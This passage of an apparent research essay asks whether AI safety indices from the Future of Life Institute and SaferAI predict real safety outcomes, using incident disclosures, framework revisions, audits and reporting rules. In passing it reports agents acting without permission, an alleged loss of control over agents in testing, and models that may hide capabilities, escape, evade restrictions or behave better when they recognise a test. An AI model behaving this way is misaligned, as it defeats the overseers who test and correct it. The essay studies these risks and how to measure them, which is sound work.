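The companies with better scores tended to weaken a larger share of the commitments they changed. The rank correlation is 0.8, which two random rankings of five companies would reach about 7% of the time. I would give this result little weight because a company that starts with demanding commitments has more room to loosen them, and several of the revisions are older than the scores. The counts also leave out the Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit.

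The most useful case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2. Version 3.0 weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened four, and added 26 new ones. Anthropic's index score was 2.67 before the revision and 2.66 after it.

The reviewers knew about Anthropic's weaker pause pledge, but they also gave credit for outside reviews of risk reports and a named officer in charge of the policy. Although these may be real improvements, a reader could not tell from the total score whether Anthropic had loosened its promises.

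A grader who relied on companies' announcements of such changes would often miss a weaker commitment. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but by Zhu's count it didn't mention 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the same revision removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research. xAI published no account of its revisions.

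Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and all the other coders were versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had fully announced a change, but much less about its direction. In a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's final coding. The finding that most changes were weakenings therefore seems fairly reliable, though another human coder has yet to repeat the work.

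A company can also weaken a promise instead of breaking it. If it loosens its pledge to pause development, it can continue development and still keep its word, so its record of keeping promises may improve even though it is doing nothing more for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and that there are no standard external audits.

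### Incidents disclosed after the July 2026 index

Soon after the institute published its July 2026 grades, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google in September. These four companies rank highest in the index.

If every group of four companies had been equally likely to disclose an incident, the chance of getting the four highest scorers of the nine would be 1 in 126. The correlation between disclosure (1 if a company disclosed an incident, 0 if not) and index score is 0.89. Taken at face value, this would mean companies with better grades are more dangerous. Early COVID-19 data similarly made well-prepared countries look worse, before researchers corrected for under-reporting and age.

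The date of a disclosure can also differ from the date of the event. Some of these events took place before the index came out, so they can't show whether the July score forecasts later incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the later disclosures are unlikely to have influenced the grades. An analyst would still need to sort the incidents by when they happened. Otherwise, a practice that a company adopted in May could appear to have failed to prevent an accident in April.

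### Why the top four might disclose more

One possible reason is that the companies with the best scores also make some of the most capable agents. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do more damage if it is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other systems. When the institute chose companies for the July index, DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models. It could have had fewer serious incidents simply because its agents were less capable.

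*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, compared the capability and safety of models from the same developer. The correlation between the two averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It was positive for some developers and negative for others, so more capable models were not consistently less safe on these tests. But the tests measure how a model tends to behave, and an incident also depends on which systems the model can access and how much damage it can do there.

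The amount of testing may matter as much. The top three companies got a C+ for Risk Assessment and Meta got a D+, while the other five got a D- or an F. If each test of an agent has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a careless developer runs 1,000 tests, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident. Its chance of having at least one incident is about 10%. A careful developer that runs 10,000 tests with half the risk per test has about a 39% chance. The careful developer is more likely to have an incident to disclose, and it may also have learned more about its models before releasing them.

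If the same outside firm set up tests for two companies, one setup mistake could cause incidents at both. The disclosures would then count as fewer than four independent events, and the figure of 1 in 126 would overstate the evidence. None of the institute's 37 indicators specifically covers how a company supervises its contractors, so a high score would be little evidence that it supervises them well.

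Finally, the top four may be more willing to disclose incidents. They have the four best grades for Information Sharing, from B+ to D+, and the other five companies have a D or D-. One indicator in that domain covers reporting serious incidents, so the index rewards companies for publishing the events that an analyst would later count against them. One company's disclosure may also lead others to search their own records, which would fit the short gap between Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures.

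These explanations are hard to separate because capability, testing and openness all rise with the score, and there are only nine companies. Incidents made public by victims or outside researchers would help, since they depend less on a company's willingness to disclose, and so would figures on the number of tests. For now, the four disclosures are equally weak evidence that high-scoring companies are less safe and that they are safer. The disclosures may have come from high-scoring companies because the score tracks size and openness, even if it has no relationship with safety.

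### Other harms give other rankings

Lower-ranked companies have also had incidents, some of them severe. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot produced racist and pro-Nazi material. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes how the company first blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, then blamed a different set of instructions. He quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who argued that such a small change could not make other companies' models behave so badly. If Bicking is right, the model's weak safeguards were a bigger problem than the instructions.

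Besides the sexual images made with Grok, the institute's July 2026 reviewers mentioned an Alibaba Cloud agent that had acted without permission, although they thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, in Google's case involving Character.ai's chatbot. As the table shows, which companies look bad depends on the outcome chosen.

| Outcome | Companies | Index scores, July 2026 |
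|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed from July to September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 2.66, 2.28, 2.01, 1.32 |
| Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm | OpenAI, Google | 2.28, 2.01 |
| Agent acting without permission, known before the index | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| Sexual images of people, including minors | xAI | 0.65 |
| No framework despite the Seoul promise | Z.ai, Mistral | 0.88, 0.33 |

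The index appears to work well if only sexual images are counted, but badly if only lawsuits over self-harm are. Neither comparison is fair, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than an equally safe one with a million, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. Military use is even harder to judge. The reviewers cited a reported link between Anthropic's models and a strike on a school, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used.

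Known harms also affect the scores. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that grades for Current Harms fell considerably in the December 2025 edition, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. An analyst therefore can't count those incidents again as outcomes, and the same will apply to the incidents disclosed since July if they lower grades in the next edition.

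### One company, several models

Giving every model the same tasks under the same conditions avoids most of the problems with disclosure and usage. The results apply to individual models, whereas an index grades the whole company. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with similar scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning can have quite different safety scores, so capability alone does not determine how safe a model is.

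A company-level score can't capture differences between models from the same developer. Suppose a company has one model that causes one incident per million hours of use and another that causes nine. If customers use the first for 90% of the time, the company's overall rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 per million hours

If users later divide their time equally between the company's two models, its incident rate rises to 5. The rate has nearly tripled even though the models, the safety framework and the whistleblowing policy have not changed.

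These differences also limit how well any company score can predict the safety of a particular model. If half of the variance in incident rates is between models from the same company, the correlation between a company's score and a model's rate can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. A customer choosing a model would therefore want that model's test results as well as its developer's score.

Good test results don't guarantee few incidents either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulations or social standards. It also warns that benchmark scores don't track real harm unless someone calibrates them against what happens in use. Comparing models under equal conditions solves unequal reporting, but researchers still have to show that the tests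 predict harm outside the laboratory.

### What incident databases count

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only the more serious ones. It also argues that the increase reflects a growing gap between how fast companies deploy AI and how well they can assure its safety.

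Incidents rose to about 2.4 times their 2023 level, but that doesn't by itself establish that AI became more dangerous per use. If usage had risen fivefold over the same period, incidents per hour of use would have fallen by about half. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was rising substantially faster, which is a good reason not to infer greater danger per use from the rising counts. People can still suffer more harm in total.

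Both of the insurance report's indices are rough. The incident index combines actual harms, attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers, the volume of text that models process, and spending by developers, and it mostly reflects consumer products. An agent that works unattended overnight may pose a very different risk from a chatbot that answers a question, so even a perfect count of users would be a poor measure of exposure for agents.

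Incident databases also need severity ratings. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database. To check the system, two human experts separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but this is a low standard given so few incidents and so much initial disagreement. An analyst who counted only severe incidents could get different results depending on which expert rated them.

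It can also be unclear which company an incident belongs to. If a bank builds a customer-service agent on another company's model and the agent leaks account details, either company could be at fault. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a related uncertainty about whether AI developers or the consumers who buy their systems should be held accountable. Always blaming the developer would make a company's safety record look worse if many careless customers used its models.

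Even with clear responsibility, a company's number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = incidents per hour × hours of use × share reported

An analyst can't tell which company is safer from incident databases alone, because they don't record how many hours each company's systems are in use or what share of its incidents each company reports. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for one company and three for another. If the first company's systems are in use for 20 times as many hours and it reports twice as large a share of its incidents, its actual rate per hour is a quarter of the second company's (10 / (20 × 2)).

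## Conditions under which an index of AI safety frameworks is informative

The evidence from other fields suggests six conditions that an index of AI safety frameworks should meet before anyone uses it to judge which developer is safer:

- Each item addresses a named hazard.
- Someone has checked what staff do as well as what the policy states.
- Independent scorers reach similar scores.
- Outcomes stay out of the score, and analysts count them per unit of exposure.
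- Scorers publish forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.
- A strong average can't make up for failing a minimum requirement.

The Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's study each meet some of these in part, and neither meets all six.

### Named hazards and checks on practice

The Corporate Library's overall grade did not predict restatements, but its accounting sub-score did. In British Columbia, a few audit elements on hazards and incidents accounted for most of the difference in construction injuries. Both results are evidence for scoring each hazard separately.

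SaferAI comes fairly close to meeting the condition because it checks whether a framework pairs a measurable danger sign with the safeguards it should trigger. For instance, a framework might state that once a model can break into well-defended networks, its safeguards must block 99% of attempts to misuse that skill. But Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and the study combines every hazard into one total. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include tests for cyberattack skills, but they also include whether a company answered the institute's survey, and answering it addresses no particular hazard. An index could meet the condition by, for example, giving model theft a separate score. That score would include only practices that make theft harder, and analysts would compare it only with thefts and simulated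 break-ins.

Checking what companies do matters because Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths, and auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the factories they audited passed factories that exceeded the pollution limit. SaferAI rates only the text of companies' frameworks, so it fails this condition by design. The Future of Life Institute's Risk Assessment domain grades assessments that companies have carried out rather than promised, but it still relies on the companies' own accounts of those assessments.

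Checking need not take much work. An assessor could pick 20 model versions at random from a company's internal records and look for proof that the promised tests took place on time. If the company had skipped the tests for one version in five, the chance of finding proof for all 20 would be about 1% (0.8²⁰).

### Scorers who agree and outcomes kept apart

Daines and colleagues found almost no correlation between most pairs of commercial governance ratings, so at least some of those ratings had to be poor measures of governance. Random disagreement also limits prediction. If two independent scorers' marks correlate at 0.5, one scorer's marks can't be expected to correlate with incidents at more than √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging k scorers raises the reliability R to

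kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

so four such scorers would reach 0.8 and raise the ceiling to 0.89. The Future of Life Institute does average several reviewers, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, and SaferAI's reviewers started from existing scores. To meet the condition, two teams would have to score the same companies without seeing each other's marks, then publish how far they differed. Ideally each team would also gather its own evidence.

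Keeping outcomes out of the practice score prevents the circularity in Leapfrog's hospital grades, which include outcomes and so would correlate with them even if the practices did nothing. SaferAI meets this part of the condition because it scores no outcomes. The Future of Life Institute grades past incidents under Current Harms, although readers can roughly remove that domain. Neither index measures exposure, which can matter a great deal. In the pandemic data, correcting for age and under-reporting changed the sign of the result. To make a similar correction possible for AI, developers would need to publish their hours of agent use and number of internal test runs alongside their incidents.

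### Forecasts and minimum requirements

Unless an index's producers forecast specific outcomes, supporters and critics can each pick the outcomes that suit them. The Global Health Security Index came out before COVID-19, which made it a better test than most, but its producers could still say afterwards that they had not meant it to predict deaths. The Future of Life Institute likewise published its December 2025 scores before the incidents of the following summer, but did not specify which incidents a low score should predict. SaferAI's study makes no forecasts either.

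Scorers could publish probabilities instead. Suppose they give one company a 20% chance of a serious incident next year and another a 60% chance, and only the second has one. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and result, is

(0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.10

A forecaster who gave both companies 40% would get 0.26, where lower is better. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone. But if, over many forecasts, the scorers do no better than someone who knows only each company's size and past incidents, the index adds nothing to prediction.

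The case for minimum requirements comes from disasters such as Texas City, where BP's good injury rates drew attention away from the risk of explosions. Neither AI index has them. Under the Future of Life Institute's method, a company with an A in five domains and an F for its safety framework would average 3.33, a B+. In SaferAI's study, xAI scored only 5% on risk treatment but 16% overall, the same overall score as NVIDIA, which scored 14% on risk treatment.

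An index could cap the grade of any company that lacks a critical safeguard. For example, it could give no more than a D to a company where nobody outside the executive team can stop a dangerous release. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind has that power, yet ranked the company third.

### Where the missing data could come from

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state's yearly summaries will combine the reports and leave out names, so an analyst would need special access to match incidents to companies. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which excludes many near misses. Stelling and colleagues write that it is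 still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 it has produced no incident data. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, and the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the same office. Outside researchers can use these reports only if regulators share them. Illinois SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028.

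Lawsuits can also reveal incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every case. No court has tested these claims, and the state brought the case under unfair-competition and nuisance law. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A study that counted a year's incidents on 31 December would therefore miss some.

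### Who chooses the auditor

California and New York do not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Under the EU code, the developer normally finds and pays its outside evaluators, although the European Commission can also appoint its own experts. Illinois could repeat Gujarat's problem, because developers will choose and pay the firms that audit them unless the state assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund.

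Developers have also promised access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI chose the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choices but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

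The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments, including any payment, depend on separate agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a team and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

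The right to publish matters as much as access. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Apollo Research's agreement is better in one respect, because it lets the group publicly explain the limits it worked under. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for security flaws, but a study should date each finding from its discovery rather than its publication.

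Outside evaluators are more likely to find problems at companies that let them in (detection bias), so even complete reports on OpenAI would not allow a fair comparison with companies that let nobody in. The Future of Life Institute already asks in its survey whether outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to the company or depend on its business. An index could show the answers next to each audit.

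### Incident reports that allow comparison

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine US industries. They identify seven design choices:

- the purpose, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
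- how close an event must come to harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report

Few reporting systems support both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to report voluntarily if they might be fined. Aviation's voluntary system avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and removing identifying details. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers may be as reluctant to take part, since they compete closely and many already withhold technical information.

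An incident-reporting system like aviation's, with voluntary and anonymous reports, would be little use for testing whether an index predicts safety outcomes. Analysts couldn't match the reports to companies, and a company with many reports may simply have staff who feel safe reporting. Comparing companies requires compulsory reports of precisely defined events, with company names available at least to approved researchers. A separate confidential system could help people learn from incidents.

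Reporting rules need to define carefully what must be reported. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent enters a system outside its permitted list, even if it causes no damage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm.

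### A study that could test the scores

The model release is a good unit for a first study, because each company has only a few index scores but many releases. Researchers would record the company's score before a release and follow the model for a year. They would also keep a copy of the framework in force at release, because companies revise their frameworks. For example, xAI's final framework left out capability thresholds that were in its draft, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of cyber skills.

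The outcomes should form a ladder from promises to harm.

| Outcome | What to record for each release | Enough cases within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept commitments | Share of promised tests and reports delivered on time | Yes |
| Audit findings | Serious faults per 100 controls checked in the same way | Unlikely before Illinois's audits begin |
| Standard third-party tests | Failure rate under identical conditions | Yes |
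| Near misses | Defined events per million hours of agent use | Probably, with compulsory reporting |
| Harm | Injuries, losses or breaches per million hours | Only for common, less serious harms |

Gray Swan's tracker could supply some of the third-party results. According to iAfrica, the company funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

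Near misses are a more promising measure than harm because they happen more often. Suppose one company has 80 near misses and another has 40 over the same number of test hours. If the events are independent, the difference is about 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If there is one harmful event for every 300 near misses, the expected total for both companies is only 0.4 harmful events. Researchers would still need to group near misses with the same cause, because those are not independent.

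Releases from one company are not independent observations either. They share staff, training methods, monitoring and often the same index score. Suppose nine companies each release four models a year, which gives 72 releases in two years. If each company's score stays the same and half of the unexplained variation in outcomes lies between companies, the correction used earlier for neighbouring countries gives

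72 / (1 + 7 × 1 × 0.5) = 16

The 72 releases provide only as much statistical information as 16 independent ones, so a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant, compared with 0.23 if all 72 were independent. Doubling the number of releases per company would raise the effective sample size only to 17, while doubling the number of companies would raise it to 32. Researchers should therefore include smaller developers. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI together cover 16 different companies.

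Researchers could score some practices, such as whether outside testers saw the model beforehand, separately for each release. Comparing a company's well-tested releases with its poorly tested ones would then remove the effect of anything that stays the same within the company. Two years could be enough to find a strong relationship between these scores and kept commitments or test results, but a null result would not rule out a weaker one.

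### Transparency without prediction

Supporters can defend an index even if its scores predict nothing, because it gathers scattered documents in one place and companies may answer its questions with facts they had not published. Cumming makes this case for the December 2025 survey, which five leading companies answered. Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows what is feasible. Once one company has committed to outside audits, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impractical.

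This defence justifies claims about disclosure, for example that one company has published a whistleblowing policy and another has not. It does not justify telling customers that they are safer with the company with the better grade, or telling a government that risk has fallen because the average grade has risen.

The claim that an index puts useful pressure on companies needs more evidence, because it concerns how companies respond. The study of KLD's environmental ratings suggests that some companies improve after a poor rating. The evidence on AI developers is unclear. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average transparency score 4 points above its 2023 level, even after the fall mentioned earlier. The researchers had changed the indicators and raised the standard for several, so neither the fall nor the overall rise shows how companies responded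 to the index. Four leading developers weakened their pause pledges while reviewers were grading them, but might have weakened them further without the grades.

Pressure from an index is also only as useful as the practices it promotes. Anyone who defends an index as a source of pressure still needs evidence that the individual practices work, even if the total score doesn't have to predict anything.

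### Disasters without precedent

Safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes that have not happened, so a validation study can test an index only against harms that do occur, such as data leaks. A developer that is good at preventing leaks might still be unable to control a model that hides its abilities. Stelling and colleagues warn that harm may be irreversible, that capabilities may improve before safeguards exist, and that models may conceal dangerous capabilities or get around restrictions. An index that predicts ordinary incidents well may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

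Researchers can't yet test whether failed safeguards would lead to catastrophe, but they can test the safeguards themselves. Suppose a company's plan works only if its tests reveal a dangerous capability, managers then stop the release, and security keeps the model from escaping or being stolen. If the tests find only half of the capabilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, the whole plan can't be expected to work more than half the time in similar cases. One such result would be enough to reject a high score for that plan.

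Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. If a monitoring system catches all of 300 planted attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Planted attacks may also be easier to catch than those a more capable model would devise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research's pilot addresses part of this problem by examining whether OpenAI's evaluations can bring out attempts to subvert control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

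Tests of this kind cover only the hazards someone has thought of. SaferAI scored all twelve companies at 10% or less on having a process to find new kinds of risk.
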